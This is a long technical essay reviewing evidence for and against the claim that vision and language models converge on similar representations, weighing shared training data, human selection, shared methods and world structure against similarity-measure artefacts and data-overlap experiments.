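Some developers now train on text that other models wrote, which makes up about 30 per cent of Nemotron-CC, the web dataset described earlier. A language model's output depends on the probabilities it assigns to words, and those depend on its representations. A second model that learns to predict this output has to reproduce some of those probabilities, and may acquire similar representations in the process. Two developers who use the same model to rewrite their training text may therefore produce models with similar representations, even if they started from different web pages.

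The closest evidence for this mechanism comes from a distillation experiment, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Shang and colleagues trained a vision network to match the similarities that CLIP assigns to pairs of images. Within ten passes through the data, the student's similarity to CLIP in its deeper layers rose from 0.48 to 0.74, on the same measure used for the displacement results below. Representations can evidently pass from one network to another, but this student was trained directly on its teacher's internal similarities. A model that learns from another only through its text receives a much weaker signal.

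Inheritance also comes too late to explain the original findings. The image networks that researchers compared in 2015 learned from photographs that people had labeled. The BLOOM and LLaMA models that Huh and colleagues tested date from 2022 and 2023, when far less of the web's text came from language models. Inheritance at most adds to the similarity of recent models.

### Why images and text are not independent samples

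Comparing vision models with language models may not avoid these difficulties, because images and text often come from the same web pages, and the same person often chose both. For example, someone who publishes a pie recipe might photograph the pie on a plate beside a fork and write about serving it. A vision model trained on such photographs learns that pies, plates and forks go together, and a language model trained on the text learns that the corresponding words do too.

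*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) describes a dataset, YFCC15M, in which this link is explicit. The dataset contains photographs that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, with the titles and descriptions they wrote. A classifier tagged around 44 million items in the larger collection it comes from as "outdoor", the most common tag, and about 11 million as relating to people. These proportions reflect what people with cameras chose to share, and the accompanying text will tend to have similar proportions.

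A vision network trained without captions never learns which sentence appeared beside which photograph, so it can't copy anything from the text. Sharing web pages with a language network therefore has no direct effect on how similar their representations are, whereas sharing duplicate documents would. The two networks can learn similar representations only if things that often appear together in photographs also tend to appear together in writing. Between modalities, the shared-data explanation therefore depends on shared selection.

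If selection is responsible, models should agree most on the broad subjects that people both photograph and discuss, and less on details that photographs include but writers leave out. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Image and text models agreed on broad categories but much less on distinctions within them. The paper describes the broad agreement as "expected from overlapping internet data", but it did not test this by varying the training data. The same pattern would arise if captions carry less detail than photographs, though longer captions closed only part of the gap in the paper's tests.

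### The same methods

Networks may also learn similar representations because they are engineered similarly. Huh and colleagues concede two ways this could happen. Researchers often aim, openly or not, to build systems that reason and perform as people do, so they may favour designs that lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A design also succeeds partly because it runs well on the available chips, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the "hardware lottery". Bosch and colleagues add that most comparisons involve convolutional networks and transformers, and that most vision models learn either to classify objects or to meet one of a few objectives that need no labels.

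*Convergence Without Understanding* gives this explanation more weight than the platonic view would suggest. Its untrained language models were more similar than its trained ones when measured by shared nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435), as well as by CKA, as described earlier, so the result does not depend on one measure. The paper calls the similarity that survives training a residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics. It also reports that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. If models became similar by getting closer to the truth, we would expect them to be most alike where they succeed. The paper suggests that on hard problems a transformer's attention spreads more evenly over the words, which makes different models process them more uniformly.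 The evidence for this is a correlation in six models.

The argument from methods explains why networks of the same design resemble each other, but it explains less well why networks of different designs do. It also can't fully replace the explanation from data, because an objective such as predicting the next word doesn't determine what a network learns without text to train on.

### The displacement results and the training-data problem

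Shang and colleagues discuss the problem of shared data more openly than most. Their study compares directions instead of distances. Take two inputs, i and j, with vectors a_i and a_j in one network and b_i and b_j in the other. The score is

cos(a_i − a_j, b_i − b_j)

The score is 1 if the step from, for example, a photograph of a dog to one of a cat points the same way in both networks, and about 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Before comparing the networks, the researchers compressed each vector to 500 numbers and rescaled each network's vectors so that they varied equally in all directions. They then fitted one rotation on 10,000 matched inputs and measured the score on others. They did this both for individual photographs and captions and for concepts, where each vector is an average over the members of a class.

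| Pairs of networks | Individual inputs | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| One of each | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The similarity between vision and language models is real but modest. Their cosine of 0.31 corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, compared with about 90 for unrelated directions. Language models are the most similar to each other, and they also share the most web text. This pattern fits the shared-data explanation, but two models of the same modality also receive more of the same information, which could also explain their similarity.

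Shang and colleagues write in an appendix that at the scale of current models "complete independence of training data is unattainable". Most of the language models they studied, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, were trained on overlapping sources such as Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia. The training data also overlaps for the vision models that learned from captioned web images. Shang and colleagues offer three reasons for thinking the result is "not solely an artifact of shared training data".

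One argument against this explanation is that vision and language models learn from different kinds of data, with minimal direct overlap. This is a good argument against document overlap as the cause. The captions in CLIP's training data don't explain the convergence either, since DINO, which learns from images alone, scored 0.306 for similarity to Llama 3, close to CLIP's 0.311. But the argument doesn't rule out shared selection, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about. Human choices also shaped the test inputs, which are Flickr photographs with captions that people wrote.

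Another reason is that similarity persists between very unequal models. In the most relevant comparison, a large CLIP network trained on captioned web images and a smaller network trained on ImageNet to fill in hidden parts of pictures scored 0.376, a little below the average for two vision models. Their training sets differ, but both consist largely of photographs that people put online. The networks also differ in size and objective, so the lower score cannot be attributed to the data. Llama 3 and the much smaller Bloomz scored 0.611, but this proves little because both learned partly from web text. The study also found that the choice of dataset had little effect among vision models with the same objective. This finding is more relevant and counts against document overlap, although the usual image datasets all reflect what people photograph. However, when the researchers trained CLIP further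 on ImageNet labels, the similarity of its deeper layers to their earlier state fell from 1.0 to 0.72, so new data and a new task together changed the geometry considerably.

The remaining reason is that networks with random settings score near zero. This is good evidence that architecture alone does not produce the result, although *Convergence Without Understanding* reports high similarity between untrained models. The two results may differ because of the measures used. A few directions of large variation can dominate CKA and nearest neighbours, while Shang and colleagues rescaled all directions to count equally. But the near-zero baseline cannot show whether the similarity comes from the world or from shared web data, because training produces it under both explanations.

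These three reasons make it unlikely that document overlap explains all of the similarity, but they barely weaken the case for shared selection. Shang and colleagues say it is still an open question how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what should happen when researchers change the data. Shared methods would add some similarity whatever the data, so a fair test needs a baseline from networks with the same design and objective but unrelated data. Training networks on separate documents is enough to test whether document overlap explains the similarity. Changing the language or modality reduces shared selection but does not remove it, because people everywhere write about and photograph many of the same things, such as food, travel and children. The strongest test would use data with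 little human selection, such as readings from an instrument that records continuously, though somebody still decided what to measure and where to put the instrument. Bosch and colleagues recommend studying smell and echolocation, where human preferences have shaped the available data less.

| Change in the data | Document overlap | Shared selection | Inheritance | World structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
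| No documents in common, same kind of source | Similarity falls sharply | Little change | Little change if the same model wrote part of both sets; otherwise a fall | Little change if both sets are rich enough |
| Different languages | Low, except where pages are translations or near-copies | Moderate, and higher for communities with similar interests | Low, unless one model wrote or translated text in both | High, and rising as models improve |
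| Different modalities | Close to the baseline | Agreement on subjects that people both depict and describe, less on what they leave unsaid | Close to the baseline, unless a model wrote the captions or made the images | Rises as models improve, up to the limit of the information both modalities carry |
| Data not selected by people | Similar only if the same recordings occur in both sets | Falls towards the baseline | None | Persists wherever the data record the same part of the world in enough detail |

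## How much convergence there is to explain

Both explanations assume that separately trained networks are similar and become more so as they improve. How similar they are affects which explanation to choose, because rough agreement about broad categories needs far less explanation than a shared representation of the world. Similarity is hard to measure because two networks with nothing in common can still have a similarity score well above zero.

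### How width and depth inflate scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that wider layers and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Developers usually make models more capable by making them wider and deeper, so this inflation can look like convergence.

Width is the number of units in a layer. Suppose two layers respond to the same n inputs in entirely unrelated ways. Over a finite set of inputs, each unit in one layer will still correlate slightly with each unit in the other by accident. Linear CKA squares these accidental correlations before adding them up, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel. For standardised, independent units, d_x in one layer and d_y in the other, the expected total is

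E‖C‖² = d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

where C is the table of covariances between the two layers' units. CKA then divides by each layer's similarity to itself, which leaves a chance score of order d/n. For two layers of equal width d whose activity spreads evenly over all directions, this works out at roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, the chance score would be 0.2 for layers of 256 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096. Real networks concentrate their activity in fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller, but it still grows with width. When Gröger and colleagues compared real vision networks on a fixed set of 1,024 images, the score that chance alone could reach rose with the combined width of the two layers (a correlation of 0.88).

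Width also exaggerates real similarity. If the true CKA of two representations is 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as the vectors gain dimensions while the number of inputs stays fixed. In a space with very many dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. Each network's table of dot products then has large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, so the two tables look alike whatever the networks have learned.

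Depth matters because researchers seldom know in advance which layers should match. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 form 768 pairs of layers, and many researchers, including Huh and colleagues, compute the score for every pair and report the highest. The highest of 768 chance scores will be above their average. Gröger and colleagues prove that the excess is at most proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of pairs. This bound grows slowly, but the excess adds to the inflation from width.

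Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is much less exposed to width, because a list of ten neighbours has ten entries however many units the layer has. For unrelated networks, each list amounts to a random draw of k items from the other n − 1, so the expected score is

chance level of mKNN = k / (n − 1)

### What a score of 0.16 amounts to

Huh and colleagues compared ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) across 1,024 captioned images, so the chance level is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. Their highest score for a vision model and a language model, 0.16, is about sixteen times that. At that score, an image's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours have an average of 1.6 items in common, compared with 0.1 for unrelated networks.

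Since 0.16 is the maximum over many pairs of layers, it is fairer to compare it with the highest score that chance would produce among several hundred pairs. If the overlaps for different items vary independently, Gröger and colleagues' variance formula gives roughly 0.013 for that score, so chance explains very little of the 0.16.

Huh and colleagues left the gap between 0.16 and 1 unexplained, but pairs of models that process the same kind of data suggest that much of it is real disagreement rather than noise. Koepke and colleagues found scores of 0.35 to 0.62 for such pairs in collections of one million and 15 million items, even though close agreement is harder to reach in larger collections. The measure evidently allows much higher scores than any vision model achieved with a language model.

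### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

To remove the effects of network width and depth from any score, Gröger and colleagues compare it with scores from deliberately mismatched data. They apply this method to images and captions.

1. Give each image to the vision model and its own caption to the language model. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image goes with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
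3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat the shuffling and scoring several hundred times.
5. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ for the top 5 per cent. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 values.
6. Rescale the real score, so that anything at or below τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

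For example, with a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0. Shuffling removes only the match between images and captions, and preserves the width, depth and internal geometry of both networks. Each round must repeat the search for the highest score, because when the researchers calibrated each pair of layers separately and took the maximum afterwards, scores for unrelated networks still rose with depth.

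The method assumes that the items are interchangeable, so a test set with clusters of related images would need a more restricted shuffle. Calibration also cannot identify the cause of a similarity. Shuffling the captions breaks the agreement between two networks whether they agree because they saw the same web pages or because they learned about the same world, so the calibrated score includes agreement from either cause.

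### Neighbours agree, but overall layouts converge less

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 language models and 17 vision models of the kinds Huh and colleagues used, for a total of 204 pairs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models. They computed the Procrustes score, which measures the fit after the best rotation, only for the 48 pairs with DINOv2 models.

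| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend in mKNN is almost unchanged. The researchers say the trends in the global scores, which use all pairs of inputs, "largely disappear". This fairly describes the corrected CKA, but values of 0.45 and 0.39 still indicate trends, though weaker ones. All 204 pairs also remained significantly more similar than shuffled data on the global measures the researchers tested for significance. So calibration removes most of the evidence that global similarity increases with capability, but some global similarity remains. Calibration has little effect on the main result of Huh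 and colleagues, which relied on mKNN.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether distances between neighbours match across networks, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs. At the narrowest setting, the calibrated scores were about zero, and they conclude that networks share neighbours but not distances. That setting may have been too narrow to detect any similarity. Koepke and colleagues report that among 1,024 Wikipedia images, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 is 0.80. For unit-length vectors, the narrowest setting would give such a pair about two billionths of the weight that an image has with itself, so the measure would hardly register any two different images, whether or not their distances matched across networks. At wider settings, Gröger and colleagues found significant similarity, but it stopped rising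 among the larger models.

Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" revision of the platonic hypothesis, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They chose the name because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about things defined by their relation to other things. The revised claim is weaker because networks with the same neighbourhoods may still have different overall layouts.

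### A global structure that also survives

Junwon You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. mKNN measures local structure and ignores distances, while CKA measures global structure and depends on the size of every similarity. Either change could explain the difference in results. To separate them, the researchers devised a global score that ignores distances.

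It uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The tree is built by going through every pair of items from closest to farthest and linking each pair unless existing links already connect them. A tree of n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. For the six words compared earlier, model A's tree links dog, wolf, cat, car, lorry and bicycle in that order, and model B's links lorry, car, bicycle, dog, cat and wolf. The trees share two of their five links (wolf to cat and car to lorry), so the score is 0.4. The score expected by chance is 2/n, which is a third for six words but only 0.002 for 1,024 items.

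On 204 pairs of vision and language models, the tree score behaved much like mKNN, with a correlation of 0.968 between the two. It was significant for every pair after calibration and generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to structure across the whole set.

But the two measures overlap by construction. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. With 1,024 items, there are at least 512 such links, so they make up at least half of the tree. The researchers acknowledge that individual links may be short and that the tree does not capture the full global geometry. The result shows that agreement about links is not limited to one way of counting neighbours, but it is weaker evidence that networks arrange distant categories in the same way.

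The study's second test, of distances, is more informative than the narrow version of CKA. The researchers kept only the links that both networks had chosen and gave each a weight according to how well the networks agreed on its length:

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the lengths of the link in the two networks, after rescaling for overall size, and τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate (it is unrelated to the calibration threshold). At τ = 1, the local score kept 85.6 per cent of its original value and the global score 83.0 per cent. At τ = 0.1, they kept 39.2 and 34.9 per cent, and at τ = 0.01, only 5.8 and 5.5 per cent. The scores also rose less steeply with model size as τ shrank.

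These losses may overstate the mismatch, because the strictest of the three settings reduces a link's weight to almost nothing if the lengths differ by 10 per cent. An average mismatch of about 16 per cent, with small mismatches more common than large ones, would produce nearly the same local figures. Whether 16 per cent is close depends on how much distances vary. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, most distances fall in a narrow range, so a mismatch of that size could make near and far items hard to tell apart. Both teams agree on the main finding, that vision and language models match better on which items belong together than on how far apart they are, but they disagree about whether to call that match local.

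### Scores on larger evaluation sets

The word "local" is also doubtful because the collection is small. The ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 per cent of the 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images. The collection may contain only a handful of vehicles besides a given sports car, so two models can select the same neighbours merely by recognising vehicles. A million images may include thousands of cars, and the vision model might then select cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model selects captions that name the same make.

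Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the same 1,024 queries and searching for their neighbours in larger collections, using representations from DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They used about one million Wikipedia items and then 15 million from LAION, removing as many near-duplicates as they could.

| Collection | mKNN, 10 neighbours | mKNN, 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia items | 0.135 | 0.058 |
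| 15 million LAION items | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In the largest collection, the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. But when the researchers set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. The models lost agreement only on small neighbourhoods.

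The score expected by chance also falls as the collection grows. For ten neighbours among 15 million, it is less than one in a million, so a score of 0.008 is roughly 12,000 times chance. The paper's own figure of about 800 times fits a collection of one million. Koepke and colleagues reply that a large multiple of chance does not amount to convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Both points are correct, since vision and language models share far more than unrelated models would but are still far from having the same representation.

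The high scores for models of the same modality show that size alone does not make the measure unreliable. They do less to rule out the effect of poor captions, because two language models can agree closely about a web caption that is too uninformative for either to match to the image. Some of the decline on LAION may therefore come from its captions. Poor captions cannot explain the whole decline, however, because the score for a fixed number of neighbours also fell as the collection grew in a separate test on ImageNet photographs with detailed captions written by a Gemini model.

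Enlarging the collection also removed the trend on which the platonic hypothesis depends. Stronger language models were more similar to DINOv2 with 1,024 items, but not with a million items and ten neighbours. The trend returned when neighbourhoods were widened to 1 per cent of the collection, as in the smaller test. Stronger language models apparently match vision models more closely on broad groupings, without a comparable gain on fine distinctions.

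The upward trend has weakened among newer models even in the original small test. Koepke and colleagues used 55 language models to test whether a line fitted to the older ones predicted how similar the newer ones were to DINOv2. They measured the accuracy of the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. R² was 0.49 when they ranked models by ability to predict text and 0.30 when they ranked them by ability to finish everyday sentences. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, it ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, because the newer models' scores had levelled off. Leaving out models with extra training after pretraining did not restore the trend.

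A plateau does not by itself count against the platonic hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues expected a ceiling and this test held the vision model fixed while the language models improved. But the plateau does make it unsafe to extrapolate from the rise among models of 2022 and 2023 to near-complete agreement.

### How the test inputs affect similarity

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that similarity depends on the test inputs as well as the models. The experiments with larger collections illustrate this, since they used the same two networks throughout and changed only the items around each query.

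The way researchers pair images with text has a similar effect. Huh and colleagues gave each image exactly one caption, though a photograph has many possible descriptions and a short caption fits many photographs. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and another with 12 generated images for each written prompt. mKNN fell as they added more captions per image or more images per prompt. In the second dataset, an image's nearest neighbour was often another image made from the same prompt, but the prompt had no duplicate, so its nearest neighbour was a different prompt. The score fell because the data included several matches for the same item, which are common in real data but missing from a one-to-one test set, and not because the networks had become less alike.

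Measured convergence also depends on how much detail the score captures. On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues compared how networks rank all pairs of photographs from most to least similar. Vision and language models matched best on the three largest directions of variation, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Adding the remaining directions reduced it to 0.55. Those smaller directions held information, because they helped to reproduce each model's own full ranking. CKA gives most of its weight to the largest directions. Vision-language pairs scored 83 to 92 per cent as high as pairs of vision models on CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent as high on the full ranking.

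These results support the view that images and text share a few broad distinctions, but the evidence on finer ones is more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. When the researchers ranked pairs within a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of that between vision models. For the class averages, the correlation was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, relative to the agreement between vision models, vision and language models agreed about as well within categories as between them. The collapse in shared neighbours therefore does not show that text carries no usable information about differences between two dogs of the same breed.

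Vision and language models therefore represent broad subjects in substantially similar ways, but details only partly so. Shared selection and world structure would both produce this pattern, for the reasons given earlier.

### Using another model's representation

Similarity between two models' representations doesn't show whether one model could use the other's in place of its own. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Plato's Key*, using facts that language models recall. Given the words "The capital of Germany is", a model normally continues with "Berlin". They took the vector that a second model produces at the word "France", rotated and rescaled it, and substituted it for the first model's vector at "Germany". The transfer worked if the first model then answered "Paris".

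The researchers replaced the vector from which the later layers look up the answer, which they call a key. The recipient still had to find "Paris" in its own parameters, so the donor supplied the question rather than the answer. The map between the models was

z_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

where z_A is the donor's vector, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average vectors, R is a rotation (or its nearest equivalent when the vectors differ in length) and s is a single number that adjusts the overall scale. The team calculated R directly from fewer than 5,000 matching facts, by the Procrustes method described earlier, and never trained either model to accept the other's vectors.

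The study covers 12 base models (models not further trained as assistants) from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers tested 20 pairings on 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors. They used one set of subjects for fitting, another for testing, and a third for choosing which layers to connect.

| Vector put in place of the original | Share of answers that changed as intended |
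|---|---|
| The recipient's own vector for the new subject | 55% (median) |
| The donor's vector, rotated and rescaled | 41% (median; range 34% to 46%) |
| Controls, including random rotations and mismatched facts | At most 2.2% |

Changing a single vector often fails even when the new vector comes from the same model, so the donor's vector should be compared with the recipient's own. It was about three quarters as effective. More flexible maps seldom did better than the rotation. A small trained network beat it in one pairing and did significantly worse in 11. Chaining two rotations through a third model kept a median 99 per cent of the direct rotation's accuracy, and a rotation that used only 256 directions from each model kept 74 per cent.

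This is stronger evidence of common structure than a successful stitch with a trained layer, since a rotation cannot reshape the donor's representation to suit the recipient. It also shows that two language models can agree on distances even if a vision model and a language model do not. A rotation with one overall scale preserves the relative distances among vectors of the same length, and here it carried over enough of the geometry for another model to use. The test is narrow, however, because it uses short factual prompts and, for each pair of models, only facts that both could already recall.

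Testing only facts that both models know is reasonable for measuring transfer, but it makes the result unsuitable for deciding why the models agree. A base model can usually name the capital of France because its training text mentioned it many times, in much the same words. The test therefore selects the facts on which the models' training texts are most likely to coincide. Several of the families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, learned from overlapping web sources. A common key for "France" could reflect facts about France, the way web text describes France, or both, since most web pages are right about its capital.

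Nine of the 20 pairings joined models from the same family, which probably share more training data than models from different developers. Their median accuracy was 43 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the other 11, and the highest accuracy, 46 per cent, was for a transfer between families, from GLM to Llama. One might expect a wider gap if shared documents were decisive. But models within a family also differ in size, and models from different families may already share so much web text that a little more makes no difference. A sharper test would fit the same kind of rotation between models whose training texts share no documents or are in different languages.

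## Experiments that vary the training data

To judge how much shared documents contribute to similarity, researchers need to control what each network learns from. They can rarely do this for large public models, but they can train small networks themselves. The most direct test of document overlap so far comes from Li and colleagues at Duke University, who in 2025 trained pairs of networks and chose how many training items the two networks in each pair shared.

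### Sharing none, some or all of the training items

The two networks in a pair learn from datasets of the same size. The datasets have a fraction α of their examples in common, and this fraction is the same within every class. Suppose a class has 500 photographs and each network gets 250. At α = 0, the networks learn from separate halves of the class. At α = 0.5, they share 125 photographs and each has another 125 of its own. At α = 1, they learn from the same 250. For text, the researchers cut a corpus into 80 equal blocks and assigned them at random. Dataset size, task and architecture stay the same, so overlap is the only systematic difference between pairs.

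The team trained image classifiers with a standard 18-layer design, ResNet-18, on small photographs from CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) or TinyImageNet (200 classes). They also trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code, on CIFAR-10. For language, they trained small transformers on either Shakespeare's works or TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by OpenAI's models. They repeated the training with ten random seeds for images and six for text, then used CKA to compare the networks' final representations, both on new items from the same source and on unfamiliar material.

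They fitted a straight line to the scores in each experiment. The table gives the two ends of these lines.

| Network and training data | Test inputs | CKA with no items in common | CKA with all items in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, CIFAR-100 | New CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Classifier, CIFAR-100 | Photographs of house numbers | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Classifier, TinyImageNet | New TinyImageNet photographs | 0.49 | 0.61 |
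| Classifier, TinyImageNet | Photographs of house numbers | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Language model, Shakespeare | Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Language model, Shakespeare | Wikipedia text | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Overlap in training data makes classifiers more alike. On new photographs from the same source as their training data, the scores lie almost exactly on the fitted line (R² of 0.98). The other lines in the table fit much less well, with R² between 0.12 and 0.53.

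Most of the similarity remains when networks share no training examples. CIFAR-100 classifiers with no photographs in common score about four fifths as high as classifiers trained on identical photographs, and for the Shakespeare models the figure is 92 per cent. Even with identical data, the CIFAR-100 classifiers have a CKA of only 0.57, presumably because random elements of training, such as the starting values, also make networks differ. That is 0.43 below the maximum of 1, and removing every shared photograph lowers CKA by only another 0.12.

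Layer width alone probably doesn't explain the 0.45. The team also computed the version of CKA that corrects for small samples, and its values covered almost the same range. They compared a single layer in each network, so searching for the best-matching pair of layers could not have inflated the result.

The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues suspect that their model was too small to learn rich representations, which would weaken any trend. A score of 0.99 also leaves almost no room to rise. An autoencoder has to keep whatever helps it reconstruct the image, such as large patches of light and colour, and these vary in much the same way in any large set of photographs.

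The paper's appendix also reports results for mKNN, the score that the case for the platonic hypothesis mainly relies on. Judging by the scales of the published graphs, mKNN stayed between about 0.84 and 0.88 for the Shakespeare models at every level of overlap, and between about 0.61 and 0.63 for the TinyStories models, so separating the texts made little difference to either. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, mKNN stayed between about 0.15 and 0.3, so the effect on mKNN could be proportionally larger than the effect on CKA.

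The two scores can also differ widely for the same networks. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CKA stayed above 0.9 and mKNN below about 0.12. These classifiers put 92 per cent of photographs in the right class, so both networks in a pair sort the photographs into much the same ten groups. That is enough for a high CKA, even if the networks arrange the photographs within each group differently.

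### Why separate halves still come from one source

Similarity scores did not fall sharply in any of these experiments when the networks had no training items in common. They should have if document overlap were the main cause of similarity. Li and colleagues conclude that overlap in training data drives similarity. Their results show that it does contribute for classifiers, but only a little.

Dividing a dataset at random changes which examples each network sees, but both halves still reflect the same world and the same human choices about what to record. Either could produce the agreement that remains, so this result does not favour one explanation over the other.

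The Shakespeare models are an extreme case. Two random halves of his works have no passages in common, but they have the same author and period, and often the same plays and characters. The 0.80 that remains at zero overlap could hardly come from the structure of the world alone, because both models learned how one man wrote. Similarly, both halves of CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the same 100 classes, chosen by the same people.

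Random division may still leave some document overlap, because near-copies of a photograph or passage can land on both sides. But the experiments may also exaggerate the importance of particular items. The image classifiers went through their training sets 70 to 100 times, giving them many chances to memorise individual pictures. Developers usually train large language models on most of their web text only once or a few times, so a particular page should influence the model less.

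### The same images with different labels

Li and colleagues also did the reverse, giving both networks in a pair the same images but varying what each had to identify. They built a dataset, ColorShapeDigit800K, from simple pictures of geometric shapes and digits. The labels can refer to any of eight shapes, ten digits and ten colours.

At the lowest level of task overlap, one network classifies the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each network classifies two properties, and they share one. For example, one classifies shape and digit while the other classifies shape and colour. At the highest level, both classify shape, digit and colour together, which makes 800 classes.

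| Task overlap | CKA on the fitted line |
|---|---|
| No property in common | 0.01 |
| One property in common | 0.33 |
| All three in common | 0.65 |

Two networks with the same design, trained on the same images, can therefore learn representations with almost nothing in common. All the networks classified about 99 per cent of images correctly, so poor training doesn't explain the difference. Four pictures can illustrate what probably happens: a circle with a 2, a circle with a 7, a square with a 2 and a square with a 7. A network that keeps only the shape could represent them as 0, 0, 1, 1, and one that keeps only the digit as 0, 1, 0, 1. The correlation and the CKA between these two lists are both zero.

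The networks also differed on pictures unlike any they had trained on. The fitted score rose from 0.10 with no shared properties to 0.44 with all three on CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 0.21 to 0.61 on pictures of house numbers.

This experiment is hard to reconcile with a simple version of either explanation. The networks trained on the same images, showing the same objects, but did not learn similar representations when their labels were unrelated. The result fits Huh and colleagues' argument about tasks fairly well, since similarity rose as the tasks required the networks to keep more information about each image. Naming one of eight shapes is also a very narrow task, so Huh and colleagues would not expect convergence there.

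### When the task is part of the data

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the tokens in its training text, so researchers cannot change the task without changing the text. Li and colleagues therefore treat each type of text as a separate task, such as predicting Shakespeare or predicting computer code. For images, they treat each class as a task.

In this version of the experiment, the researchers trained each language model on up to three of six corpora, which included children's stories, code, textbooks and Wikipedia articles, and varied how many corpora two models shared. On text from corpora that neither model had seen, the fitted CKA rose from 0.58 when the models shared no corpora to 1.00 when they shared all of them. This increase of 0.42 is six times the 0.07 increase from sharing passages between the Shakespeare models, which was measured on Shakespeare. So for these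 small models, learning from the same type of text seems to matter much more than learning from the same passages.

Shared selection predicts this result, but the world's structure could also produce it, since stories and code are about different things and a small model trained on both learns little about most of the world. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the line fits loosely (R² of 0.48) and its lower end may be an extrapolation. Two models trained on three corpora each, with none in common, would leave none of the six unseen for testing. Models that shared a corpus also shared documents, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of sharing a corpus from the effect of sharing documents.

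In the corresponding experiment with image classes, CIFAR-100 classifiers with more classes in common were more similar on digits and house numbers but, oddly, less similar on photographs from the common classes. Similarity on those photographs fell from about 0.75 when a fifth of the classes were common to about 0.67 when four fifths were. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the wider spread of features that more classes produce. The test itself may also contribute. When few classes are common, the test photographs fall into a few distinct groups, and two networks can easily represent those groups similarly, as the CIFAR-10 classifiers did.

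### Why the mutual-information figures are not a ranking

Li and colleagues summarise their experiments using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap between two networks reduces uncertainty about their CKA. A value of zero means that knowing the overlap does not help predict the CKA.

| What the two networks had in common | Mutual information with CKA |
|---|---|
| Training items | 0.360 |
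| Task, with identical images | 0.566 |
| Items and task together | 0.747 |

These figures are weak evidence that the task matters more than the data, because they come from different networks and datasets. The figure for the task comes only from ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ColorShapeDigit800K, an artificial dataset not used for the other two figures. The figure for training items is an average across classifiers, autoencoders and language models, with each architecture weighted equally. The autoencoder's scores hardly changed, which lowers that average. The researchers could not test the effect of the task on the same networks and data, so what its figure would be there is unknown.

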